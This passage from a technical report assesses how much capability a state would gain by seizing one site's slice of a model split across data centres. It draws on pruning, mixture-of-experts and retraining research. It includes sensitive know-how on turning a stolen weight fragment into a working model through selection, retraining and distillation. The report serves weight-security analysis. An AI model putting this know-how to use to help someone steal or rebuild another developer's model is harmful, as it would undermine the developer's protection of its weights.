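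Removing more of the model weakens this effect. With a random 70 percent of the neurons missing, the heads neither help nor hurt much, and the model is close to guessing. The slice held by one of four sites may therefore be less misleading than the slice held by one of two, simply because it computes less.

The task with years depends on different parts of GPT-2, mainly its feed-forward networks. The prompt gives the year in which something began and the first two digits of the year in which it ended, and the model has to add two digits that make the end year later than the start year. With a random half of its neurons missing, the model's top choice was never valid, and with half of its heads missing, it was valid 1 percent of the time. The abilities a slice loses first would depend on which parts of the full model perform each task.

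Faumi and Sumanathilaka caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models, which have more heads and spread their work more widely. They also tested only two circuits. Their results suggest that a damaged model can be wrong in a consistent direction, but they are a poor guide to how a slice of a frontier model would score.

### Removing heads and neurons together

Mugnaini, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLMs with AMP*, removed both kinds of part from Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. Their method, AMP, takes the same share of heads and neurons from every layer, which is also how tensor parallelism divides a model. To decide which parts to remove, it runs 50 sample texts through the full model. A head's importance is

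I = ‖hW‖₁,

where h is the head's output, W is its block of the output matrix, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values. This measures how much the head adds to the residual stream. A neuron's importance is the average absolute value of the number that it multiplies by its outgoing weights.

After the removal, the researchers lightly fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added weights on 52,000 instructions with answers. Both steps together took about four hours on one consumer graphics card. To check their measure of importance, they also tried removing random parts and the parts it ranked most important. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing gives about 35. The scores for chosen removal are from fine-tuned models, and those for random removal presumably are too. The counts of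 heads are calculated from the model's dimensions.

| Removed from each layer | Share of all weights | Random parts | Least important parts | Most important parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 3 of 32 heads, 9% of neurons | 9% | 62.4 | 67.7 | 36.0 |
| 7 of 32 heads, 22% of neurons | 21% | 57.0 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| 10 of 32 heads, 31% of neurons | 30% | 51.9 | 61.0 | 35.5 |

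After randomly losing 30 percent of its weights, the model scores halfway between its full score and guessing. From 7 to 10 missing heads, the score falls by about 1.7 points per head. At that rate, it would be about 42 percent with 16 heads missing and would reach guessing with about 20 missing. Each site would lack 16 heads if the model were split across two sites, and 24 if it were split across four. This is a rough extrapolation from multiple-choice tests, which damaged models handle best.

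The last column shows that removing the most important 9 percent of the parts reduces the model to guessing, even after fine-tuning. Those parts probably include the neurons with super weights, which are unusually active. Removing a random 31 percent leaves any particular neuron in place about two times in three, whereas a site that holds half of a divided model has that neuron only half the time. If a model depends on one neuron, the two governments' slices could therefore differ widely in quality, even though they contain the same number of weights.

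Mugnaini and colleagues also removed up to 51 percent of the weights, or 17 of 32 heads, but only when they chose what to remove. At 51 percent, perplexity was 6.18 times as high without fine-tuning as with it. A state that ran its slice without fine-tuning would therefore probably get lower scores than those in the table.

A newer model of similar size does worse after losing half of its parts, even when researchers choose those parts carefully. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of choosing what to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own method uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to every weight to estimate how much the output would change without each head or neuron. The table gives its results. SVAMP contains short maths word problems. The average covers SVAMP, MBPP and three multiple-choice tests, and guessing would give an average of about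 20 percent.

| Removed from the layers | Perplexity | HellaSwag (%) | SVAMP (%) | MBPP (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 71.1 |
| 20% | 13.4 | 66.8 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 55.1 |
| 33% | 20.4 | 53.9 | 20.7 | 7.2 | 39.8 |
| 50% | 48.9 | 37.7 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 27.8 |
| 50%, then light fine-tuning | 25.8 | 49.9 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 38.0 |

With half of the weights in its layers removed, the model can solve almost no programming tasks. Models pruned with the other four methods solved none at this level, and each solved at most 4.4 percent of the tasks with 20 percent of the weights removed. Fine-tuning restored some multiple-choice accuracy but very little programming ability.

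Ai and colleagues also let their method remove more from some layers than from others, and different shares of heads and neurons. When they ranked parts only within each layer, perplexity at 50 percent removal rose from 49 to 90. When they removed equal shares of heads and neurons, it rose to 102. A tensor slice from an even division between two sites would be subject to both restrictions, and the site could not choose its parts at all.

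### SliceGPT

SliceGPT, a pruning method from 2024, sounds as if it produces tensor slices, but it cuts in a different direction. It narrows the residual stream, whereas a tensor slice keeps the full width and has fewer heads and neurons. The method first rotates the stream's coordinates. If Q is a rotation matrix and Qᵀ reverses it, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW),

so the model computes the same result from rotated vectors and rotated weights. The rotation is chosen so that most of the variation in sample text falls into the first few coordinates, and the method then deletes the last ones.

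Two tokens might have the vectors (3, 3) and (2, 2.2). Deleting the second number from each would lose about half of the information. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (4.24, 0) and (2.97, 0.14), after which deleting the second number would lose very little. Tensor parallelism involves no such rotation, and someone who seized one site couldn't use one to recover what that site lacks, because the other site's weights would still be missing.

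SliceGPT's scores therefore can't be used to estimate how well a tensor slice would perform. They are also low by current standards. In the comparison by Mugnaini and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B averages 51.5 percent after SliceGPT removes 30 percent of its weights, close to the 51.9 percent after random removal. Ai and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solved no SVAMP or MBPP problems after SliceGPT removed 20 percent, and that the method is extremely sensitive to the choice of sample text.

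### The cost of losing attention heads

An expert subset normally keeps every attention head, while a tensor slice loses equal shares of its heads and neurons. Experiments that remove only heads suggest that this difference matters, even though attention is a small part of most models.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, removed up to half of the heads from five models without retraining them or changing the feed-forward networks. They compared several ways of choosing which heads to remove. The table shows perplexity for the three larger models. The first figure in each cell is from the best method for that model and share of heads removed, and the second is from the worst.

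| Heads removed | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 18.5 to 258 | 11.1 to 1,608 | 14.3 to 107 |
| 25% | 27.9 to 479 | 17.7 to 345 | 13.3 to 473 |
| 50% | 152 to 2,034 | 47.9 to 20,009 | 54.1 to 1,072 |

Half of the heads in a model like LLaMA-3-8B make up only about 8 percent of its weights, yet removing them leaves it with a perplexity of 48 at best. Ai and colleagues measured about the same perplexity in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B after removing half of everything in its layers. Dewage and colleagues' best method for choosing heads uses gradients from the full model, which a seized site would not have. They did not test random removal. Their weaker methods are not random either, but they show how much perplexity can rise when the heads are chosen poorly.

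In recent models, groups of attention heads also share keys and values, which these tests only partly capture. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 32 heads per layer in eight groups of four. Tensor parallelism would normally keep each group at one site, so each site would hold four complete groups per layer if the model were split across two sites, and one group if it were split across eight. Removing heads one at a time usually leaves some heads in most groups. If heads that share keys and values do similar work, losing whole groups would do more harm than losing the same number of heads spread across groups.

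In a further test, Mugnaini and colleagues removed 30 percent of LLaMA-2 7B's weights, either only from attention or only from the feed-forward networks, and fine-tuned the model each time. Removing 30 of the 32 heads in every layer left an average score of 37.6 percent, hardly better than guessing. Removing the same number of weights from the feed-forward networks, about 47 percent of the neurons, left a score of 56.9 percent. If the model were split across 16 sites, each tensor slice would also have only two of the 32 heads per layer, and it would lack most of the model's neurons.

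### Missing neurons inside experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tensor slice also lacks some of the neurons in every expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tested six open models with a random 10 or 25 percent of these neurons missing from every layer. Attention, the routers and any shared experts stayed intact, so the experiment covers only part of what a tensor slice would lack.

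The researchers compared this with chosen removal. They score a neuron by

I = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖b‖,

where a is the neuron's activity for a token, p is the weight that the router gives its expert, and ‖b‖ is the length of its outgoing weights. The sum covers all tokens in a sample of text. They calculate this separately for 11 kinds of text, including programming, mathematics and Chinese, and combine the results to decide which neurons to keep.

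The next table compares the scores, in percent, after random and chosen removal of a quarter of the neurons. The scores for random removal were calculated from the published differences between the two, and those for chosen removal are from the better of two ways of combining the scores.

| Model | HumanEval: full | Random | Chosen | MATH-500: full | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
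| Qwen3-30B | 87.2 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.2 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 90.6 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96.3 | 87.8 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 96.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 91.5 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 55.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 43.9 | 18.3 | 41.5 | 22.6 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| OLMoE | 37.2 | 6.1 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 24.6 |

Qwen3-30B's coding and math scores drop suddenly as neurons are removed at random. With 10 percent missing, the model still solves 84 percent of HumanEval and 93 percent of MATH-500. With 25 percent missing, it solves almost nothing on either, but it still scores about 71 percent on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice Chinese exam questions, compared with 83 percent for the full model.

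Super experts could explain the collapse. Three neurons in Qwen3-30B carry the weights that create its attention sinks. Removing 10 percent of neurons at random has a 27 percent chance of hitting at least one of the three, and removing 25 percent has a 58 percent chance. The larger removal may have hit one by chance. Repeating the experiment while keeping these three neurons would show whether losing ordinary neurons is enough to cause the collapse.

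The two later Qwen models lose at most about 13 points on any of the tests when a random quarter of their neurons is missing. One reason may be that their experts are smaller and more numerous, with 256 per layer rather than 128. Another may be that they depend less on super experts, because Alibaba's researchers had by then found a way to suppress the extreme values. Qwen3-30B's collapse is not typical of Alibaba's newer models, so a state that seized a slice of a newer one might get more from it than the older results suggest.

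### The nearest comparison of the two fragments

Experiments that randomly removed parts of Qwen3-30B don't show whether losing whole experts or losing neurons harms the model more. With a random quarter of its experts missing, the model solved no LiveCodeBench problems in tests by Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, and with a random quarter of its neurons missing, it solved almost no HumanEval problems. LiveCodeBench is harder, but both scores are too close to zero to compare usefully. A comparison with 10 percent missing would be more informative, but only the neuron experiment covers that amount.

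The contrast is clearer when researchers choose which half to remove. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by how strongly small changes in their weights would affect the model's errors on programming tasks, and tests three versions of Qwen3-30B. One keeps the half of the experts that REAP selects. Another keeps the highest-ranked half of all neurons, regardless of which expert they are in, so some experts stay almost whole and others nearly disappear. The third keeps exactly half of the neurons in every expert, which is how tensor parallelism would divide them. The test scores are percentages.

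| Test | Full model | Half of the experts | Half of the neurons, best overall | Half of the neurons in every expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.2 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 88.0 | 85.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 96.0 | 93.6 | 68.0 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 75.1 | 61.5 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 79.5 | 50.2 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| C-Eval | 83.4 | 46.4 | 67.8 | 49.0 |

The version with whole experts writes code and solves maths problems nearly as well as the full model, but loses much of its knowledge. The version with the best neurons overall keeps more knowledge but can hardly write code. The version shaped like a tensor slice does badly at nearly everything, even though its neurons were selected for programming and it still has all its attention heads.

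Part of the contrast comes from the calibration data, since REAP's version was tuned on general text and code. When the researchers selected neurons using only the five kinds of text that involve writing answers, the version with the best neurons overall rose from 0.6 to 63.4 percent on HumanEval and from 4.0 to 66.8 percent on MBPP. Both scores are still well below what the whole experts achieve.

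The gap between the fragments also depends on the model and on how much is missing. With a quarter removed, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 71.9 percent over 11 tests when it kept chosen neurons and 69.0 percent when it kept chosen experts, against 74.7 percent for the full model. Both reduced versions had about 23 billion weights left. When Qwen3.5-35B kept half of the neurons in every expert, selected for programming, it still solved 73 percent of HumanEval but only 36 percent of MATH-500. In these cases, a slice through every expert is damaged but still useful, as long as attention is intact and someone with the full model has picked the neurons.

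Operators could use the same measurements to make a slice less useful. When the researchers removed the 10 percent of neurons that matter most for programming, all six models scored 0.4 percent or less on HumanEval and MBPP. Removing a random 10 percent lowered no model's score by more than 16 points on any test. Neurons can be reordered within an expert without affecting the full model, so an operator could put those that matter for programming at one site without slowing the model. The other site's slice would then be almost useless for programming, but the first site's would be better than a random one. As with important experts, the partners could instead spread these neurons evenly, but it isn't known how a model performs with half of them.

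### Running with some of the sums missing

Engineers have also skipped some of the sums between working tensor-parallel devices. Sync-Point Drop, a 2025 method, skips the attention sum in layers that tolerate it. Each device then continues using only its own part of the attention output, as a lone site would, but for only half a layer at a time. The other devices are still running, and the sum after the feed-forward network combines the results from all of them.

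The method's success in some layers suggests that the heads on different devices partly duplicate each other's work there. It is weak evidence about a seizure, which permanently removes every sum in every layer. When an error occurs in one layer of the divided model, the other devices correct it within that layer, but in a lone slice it would persist to the final output. The engineers also test the complete model to find the layers that tolerate the method, whereas someone who seizes one site cannot choose which layers lose their sums.

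No published experiment appears to remove a random half or more of both the heads and the neurons from a recent large model. In the closest experiments, GPT-2, which is tiny, lost only heads or only neurons at a time, LLaMA-2 7B lost at most 30 percent at random, and the mixture-of-experts models kept all of their attention. Llama-3.1-8B lost half of both, and even though researchers chose which parts to remove, it could then write almost no working code. A random half of that model would very probably do no better. The result is less certain for a much larger model, because it may have more redundancy, and because the tolerance of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 for missing neurons shows that newer designs can differ sharply from older ones. Anyone able to run a large open model could easily do the experiment by setting the weights of a random half of the heads and neurons in every layer to zero, and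 repeating this with several draws on tests that require long answers.

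## Retraining a fragment into a working model

A state that seizes a data centre gets chips as well as weights, so it could train its fragment of the model until the surviving parts learned to work without the missing ones. In 2018, Martic and colleagues proposed splitting models between several parties, and judged the protection this gives by how much retraining a fragment would need. Later research on pruned language models shows how well a retrained fragment might perform.

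### The cost of completing a model

Martic and colleagues call the task model completion. An attacker has all the training data and some of a trained model's weights, and wants the original performance back. They define its hardness as

H(α) = min E[C′(ℓ_α) / C(ℓ_α)],

where C(ℓ) is the number of steps the original training took to bring the error down to ℓ, and C′(ℓ) is the number that retraining takes. E stands for the average over repeated runs, and the minimum is over all retraining methods the attacker could use. The target ℓ_α lies a fraction α of the way from the untrained model's error to the best error reached in training, so α = 1 means full recovery. If training took 100,000 steps and retraining takes 40,000, the hardness is 0.4. It can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always ignore the fragment and train from scratch.

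The researchers trained five models, reset one layer or block at a time to random values, and retrained all the weights. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs, A3C and Rainbow play Atari games, and IMPALA plays in a 3D game world. The table shows the hardness as a percentage of what the original training took to reach the same level. Each range covers the layers tested.

| Model | Full recovery | 80% of the progress | Half of the progress |
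|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44 | 8–22 | 6–18 |
| ResNet50 | 34–36 | 2–10 | 2–9 |
| A3C | 11–92 | 5–100 | 7–100 |
| Rainbow, with the old model's experience | 39–52 | 26–35 | 25–34 |
| Rainbow, without it | 70–71 | 59–66 | 49–58 |
| IMPALA | 39–51 | – | 28–62 |

Full recovery took about 40 percent as much training as the original model in many cases, which Martic and colleagues think could be prohibitive for a model that takes months or years to train. For DeepSeek-V3, 40 percent would be 5.9 trillion tokens, or about three weeks on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. Retraining would delay a state with that many chips but would hardly stop it.

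Retraining may need less compute than these experiments used. ResNet50's first layer has fewer than 10,000 weights and one of its later blocks has 6 million, yet recovering from a reset of either took about 35 percent as much training as the original run. The training schedule probably explains why these figures are so similar. Networks often improve sharply when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, is lowered. The original run lasted 60,000 batches, and the retraining run lowered its learning rate for the last time after 20,000, a third of that. If every version recovered just after this point, the figure would be about 35 percent whichever layer was missing. Martic and colleagues tried only a few retraining methods and describe their results as upper bounds.

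In the game experiments, recovery took much less training when records of the full model's behaviour were available. Rainbow learns from a store of its recent moves and their results. Full recovery took 39 to 52 percent of the original training with the trained model's store intact, and about 70 percent when the researchers emptied it. A language model's closest equivalent is a log of its answers, and a data centre that serves users may hold many of these logs. Partners who want a seized fragment to be of little use would therefore have to protect the logs too.

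Martic and colleagues tested only missing layers, whereas a tensor slice or an expert subset has gaps in every layer. They expected such gaps to be easy to repair because of dropout and the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a small subnetwork does all the important computation. Anyone who held that whole subnetwork would have nothing left to recover, but an arbitrary division of the model would normally split it.

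### Restoring the original or training a smaller model

A state might want to restore the original model or settle for a good smaller one. To restore the original, it would replace the missing weights with new ones and train until the model matched its former performance. Hardness measures how difficult this is. To get a smaller model, it would train only the parts it has. Language model researchers almost always pursue the second goal, because developers prune models to make them cheaper to run.

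A smaller model can be useful without matching the original, so success in these studies doesn't mean that the original is easy to restore. Most of them also use the original as a teacher, a method called distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns from the word that comes next in a text, and its loss for that word is −log p(w), where p(w) is the probability it gave to the correct word w. In distillation the loss is

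−Σ q(v) log p(v),

where q(v) is the probability that the full model gives to each word v in the vocabulary. The smaller model thus learns how plausible the full model considers every possible next word. A seized site can't run the full model, so it can't calculate q.

### Early results: Sheared LLaMA and Minitron

*Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023) pruned Meta's LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion weights, then trained both versions without a teacher on 50 billion tokens of public text, 2.5 percent of the 2 trillion tokens Meta had used. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) pruned NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B to about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. It then trained the resulting Minitron models on 94 billion tokens, about 1.2 percent of the original 8 trillion, with the full model as teacher. The table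 gives scores in percent.

| Model | Teacher | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | – | 78.6 | 46.6 | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Sheared LLaMA, 2.7B | No | 70.8 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron-4 15B | – | 84.6 | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
| Minitron 8B | Yes | 80.7 | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Minitron 4B | Yes | 75.0 | 58.6 | 24.1 | 23.3 |

Sheared LLaMA can still choose a sensible ending for a text, but it does little better than guessing on MMLU's exam questions. Its small size may be part of the reason, because other open models with about 3 billion weights scored only 25.9 to 27.0 percent at the time. Minitron 8B keeps nearly all the abilities of the model it was pruned from, with about half the weights.

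Muralidharan and colleagues also measured how much the teacher contributes by training three 4-billion-weight models with equal computation. The first started from random weights and scored 24.4 percent on MMLU. The second started from the pruned model, trained without a teacher, and scored 24.6 percent. The third started from the same pruned model, trained with a teacher, and scored 37.8 percent. Their HellaSwag scores were 46.2, 50.9 and 51.0 percent, respectively. In this experiment, the surviving weights helped with the ordinary text in HellaSwag even without a teacher, but not with the exam questions in MMLU. The pruned models had lost 73 percent of the original's weights, about as much as a site lacks when four sites share a model.

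Both projects used the full model to decide what to keep, and both narrowed the residual stream, which a tensor slice keeps at full width. In one of their short tests, Muralidharan and colleagues removed only heads and neurons, as tensor slicing does. After retraining on 1.8 billion tokens with a teacher model, that version predicted text almost as well as versions with a narrower stream.

Retraining on public text may not restore every ability equally. Xia and colleagues found that their pruned model recovered quickly on code and slowly on general web text, so they trained it on more web text. They warn that a pruned model may not recover well in subjects that the new training text doesn't cover. A state would face this problem with any skill that the developer had taught from private data.

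### How much of a head start the surviving weights give

The fairest test of a fragment's value is to train both it and a model of the same shape that starts from random weights, then compare them. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this without a teacher model. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, made several pruned versions by removing about half of it in different ways, and trained each version on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained models of the same shapes from scratch, both on the same 50 billion tokens and on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 34.

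| What remains | New model, 50 billion tokens | Pruned model, 50 billion | New model, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 32 heads and 46% of neurons, full stream | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| All heads, 64% of neurons, 75% of the stream | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| All heads, 53% of neurons, 84% of the stream | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Half of the layers, complete | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

The first row is the closest to a tensor slice, which would have 16 heads and half of the neurons if two sites shared the model. Starting from the surviving weights adds nearly nine points. A new model of the same shape still scored slightly lower after five times as much training, so the pruned model needed less than about a fifth of the training to reach this target. This fraction resembles Martic and colleagues' hardness, but the target is only what a half-size model can reach, not the original's performance.

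Xu and colleagues' original model was trained on only 200 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama-3 models on more than 15 trillion. Weights from a longer training run may contain knowledge that a new model would need far more text to learn. A fragment of a frontier model could therefore give a larger head start than the table shows.

The head start shrinks as more of the model is removed. It was much smaller after removing 62.5 or 75 percent of the weights, and had almost disappeared at 81 percent. *Small LLMs* removed layers or narrowed the model, so its results only approximate a tensor slice. They still suggest that a quarter of a model gives much less than half the head start that half a model gives, and that an eighth may be no better than random weights.

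*Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar change around the halfway point in models that process images as well as text. When the researchers removed up to 45 percent of a model, fine-tuning on 5 percent of the data gave more than 90 percent of the performance achieved with the full dataset. When they removed more than 50 percent, the models needed the full dataset. The study describes this as a shift from recovering old abilities to relearning them. If a model is divided evenly between two sites, each site holds half of it, which puts it at that boundary.

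These results support only part of the dropout argument. Gaps spread over every layer don't prevent recovery, and a few percent of the original training can restore fluent text and simple reasoning. But exam knowledge and mathematics recover more slowly, especially in small models retrained without a teacher model. Martic and colleagues' image models also regained most of their performance with little training but needed much more to regain the rest.

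### Retraining with half of the experts

For mixture-of-experts models, the most informative study is *SlimQwen*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team. They reduced Qwen3-Next from 80 billion weights to 23 billion by cutting the experts per layer from 512 to 256, removing a quarter of the layers and narrowing the residual stream by a quarter. They then trained the smaller model on 120 billion tokens. EvalPlus tests programming, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the average covers eight tests. Scores are in percent.

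| Model | Average | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.7 | 85.2 | 62.9 | 90.1 | 74.1 |
| New small model, with teacher | 61.7 | 65.1 | 34.5 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Pruned model, no teacher | 70.0 | 72.8 | 48.2 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| Pruned model, with teacher | 73.5 | 75.7 | 51.2 | 83.2 | 69.3 |

Without a teacher, the pruned model reaches 85 percent of the full model's average and beats the new model by eight points, even though the new model had a teacher. In the Minitron test, by contrast, a pruned model without a teacher showed no learning on MMLU. *SlimQwen* started from a much stronger model, and its pruned version may have been good enough for the surviving knowledge to show up in exam scores.

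An expert subset keeps every layer and the full width of the residual stream, which would make it easier to start retraining. But the start would also be harder in one way. Tang and colleagues kept the most important experts and merged some of the others into them, whereas whoever seized a site couldn't merge experts the site doesn't hold.

More training brought the pruned model only a little closer to the original. With a teacher and 400 billion tokens instead of 120 billion, its MMLU score rose from 75.7 to 75.9 percent, and its MMLU-Pro score from 51.2 to 53.0. The full model scores 62.9 on MMLU-Pro, and a model with less than a third of the weights may never reach that score, even with more training.

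A short training run can help a lot when a model has lost fewer experts. *MoNE* (2025) compares ways to shrink OLMoE by 25 percent and then train it on 2 billion tokens of its original training text. A version with pruned experts regained 14.0 points of average accuracy, and one with merged experts regained 8.5. The training ran on 16 chips for speed, but *MoNE* notes that one would have been enough. OLMoE is small and its developers published its training data, whereas a state that seized part of a closed model might not find the data at the site.

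### Does retraining make up for a random selection?

In the long-training studies, researchers chose which parts to keep, whereas a seizure leaves a more or less random set. The question is whether enough training removes the disadvantage of starting from a random set.

After a short retraining run, a model still clearly performs worse if the parts to remove were chosen badly. In the test by Mugnaini and colleagues, models with parts removed at random performed well below those with parts removed selectively, presumably after the same light fine-tuning. Muralidharan and colleagues compared a good and a poor way of ranking parts, and the poor ranking still gave a worse model after 1.8 billion tokens of retraining.

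Further training narrows the gap between small models whose parts were selected with more or less care. Xia and colleagues varied the effort spent on selection within a total budget of about 5 billion tokens. Before further training, the model from the least careful selection had a perplexity of 13.0, and the model from the most careful had 8.0. Afterwards the figures were 7.5 and 7.1, although the most careful selection had left fewer tokens for training.

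Tang and colleagues found the same with experts. They reduced a smaller model from 24 billion weights to 6 billion using nine combinations of pruning, merging and measures of importance, then trained each version on 400 billion tokens. MMLU scores were all between 68.7 and 69.7 percent and GSM8K scores between 70.7 and 74.3, and no method was best on every test. Without retraining, Kimi-K2 had been able to write working code with one measure of importance but not with another.

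None of the nine versions kept a random set of experts, so the experiment doesn't show that selection stops mattering altogether. A random half can lack super experts, for example. Further training can presumably recreate the extreme values that super experts produce, since ordinary training creates them, but none of these studies measures how long that takes. The most direct test would be to train a random half and a chosen half of the same model on 100 billion tokens or more, without a teacher.

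### What a seizing state could not copy

Many of the best recent results depend on the full model. In *ShortOPD* (2026), a pruned model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the full model assigns to each word. This raised the average score on written tasks from 16–20 to 51–59, or 69 to 78 percent of the full model's score. The method scored six to nine points higher than ordinary distillation after the same number of steps. The versions pruned only in width were missing 21 to 30 percent of the weights, less than a site would lack under any even split.

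*Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (2026) adds temporary weights during distillation, then merges them into the model. When half of a model has been removed, this method retains up to 8.4 points more reasoning performance than other recovery methods. *ReCal* (2026) removes only neurons from two Qwen3 models and uses each unpruned model as the teacher. A state with only one fragment couldn't reproduce these results or the weight update that Markovic-Voronov and colleagues apply to surviving experts.

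*Sheared LLaMA*, *Small LLMs*, *MoNE* and the version of *SlimQwen* trained without a teacher show that a fragment can recover through ordinary training on text, without distillation. But all four used the full model to choose which parts to keep, so their results overstate what a seized fragment would achieve.

The computation used in these studies would not deter a well-equipped state. At the pace of DeepSeek-V3's training run, training on 120 billion tokens would take about ten hours on 2,048 chips, and 400 billion about a day and a half. A larger model would take longer, but training on this many tokens would still be a small task compared with the original training.

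### The open-weight alternative

Retraining a fragment makes sense only if the result is better than what the state could get by downloading the best open-weight model of similar size and training it further on the same chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is free to download in full, so nobody would need to seize half of it.

*The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes the alternatives in late July. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. It ranked fourth among all models on one widely used index, where only Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, which was listed in two configurations, scored higher. Among the models whose weights were already public, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai came first, ahead of DeepSeek's V4 and MiniMax's M3. Alibaba had previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion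 parameters, and said it would publish the weights. The strongest open model from a Western company was Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which had 975 billion parameters and a smaller version with 276 billion. Rankings change from month to month, so a newer model may be the best choice at the end of the year.

Open models are now so close to the leading closed ones that a fragment may be no better than an open model if it loses much performance. *SlimQwen*'s pruned model, retrained without a teacher, had an average score 15 percent below the full model's, even though its parts were well chosen. If half of a frontier model lost as much, a complete open model of the same size could well be better. The fragment would be more attractive if it came from a model far ahead of anything public, such as an unreleased one.

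In earlier results, Minitron 8B, a retrained half of Nemotron-4 15B, scored 63.8 percent on MMLU, while the open models Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B scored between 64 and 65.3. Even with a teacher and carefully chosen parts, it was only about as good as models anyone could download.

Xia and colleagues tested the alternative, training an existing small model further, on INCITE-Base-3B, an open model about as large as their pruned 2.7-billion-weight Sheared LLaMA. INCITE was better at first but stopped improving, and the pruned model overtook it. They acknowledge that they may not have trained INCITE in the best way, and they expect the advantage to depend on how much better the source model is than the existing small one. LLaMA2-7B averaged 64.6 percent on their tests, about ten points above INCITE's 54.7. The pruned model ended at 56.7, so it would have scored below an open model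 that came within seven points of LLaMA2-7B.

A state could also use an open model as the teacher for its fragment, in place of the original model. Ferrari notes that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for some of Inkling's training. But the fragment would learn mainly what the open model can already do, and the state could use that model directly.

Whether a fragment is worth retraining depends heavily on how many sites the model was split across. Half of a much better model might be worth retraining, especially if it is a subset of the experts with the attention layers intact. An eighth of an ordinary model, cut by tensor parallelism, would probably be little better than random weights as a starting point, while a complete open model retains what it learned from trillions of tokens.

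## Models trained so that their parts can run separately

Developers trained nearly all of the models discussed so far to run whole, and researchers cut or shrank them afterward. A developer can also train a model so that some of its parts work without the rest, usually to save memory, let data owners withdraw their contributions or reduce traffic between chips. None of the projects below studied seizure, but they show that the training method can greatly change how useful a fragment of a given size is.

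### Experts from separate data owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe a mixture-of-experts model from the Allen Institute for AI that combines the knowledge of several organisations without any of them sharing their data. It works as follows:

1. All the data owners start from the same public model, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens of public web text.
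2. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward networks and puts the copies beside the originals, which gives every layer two experts, one public and one private.
3. The owner trains the private expert and its router vector on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public expert and the attention weights stay fixed.
4. The owners put all their private experts into one model and stack the router vectors. To withdraw, an owner deletes its expert and its router vector.

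Each private expert is trained alongside the same fixed public expert, so the private experts also work with each other. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, a version with four experts averaged 38.8 percent on a range of tests, barely above the public model's 36.9 percent. With the step included, the average was 46.7 percent before any further tuning of the router.

The table shows scores in percent with different sets of experts. The last two rows use a stronger public model, trained on 4 trillion tokens.

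| Experts in the model | MMLU | Maths (two tests) | Programming (four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 |
| Public, maths, code, educational text | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Public and seven private experts | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 |
| Stronger public model only | 63.1 | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| Stronger public model, maths, code | 65.2 | 51.0 | 18.9 |

Adding four more experts to the maths, code and educational ones hardly changed the maths and programming scores. Removing the news expert from the full model made it worse at writing news but left its performance on other tasks about the same.

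A site with the public part and one private expert could run exactly the two-expert model that the owner trained, which has about 11 billion of the full model's 37 billion weights. Shi and colleagues give no scores for such a pair, but results for the version with only two private experts suggest that the maths expert alone would bring most of the gain in maths. A state that seized the site would not get the other owners' specialities, but it would have a complete model, whereas an ordinary subset of experts has gaps in nearly every layer.

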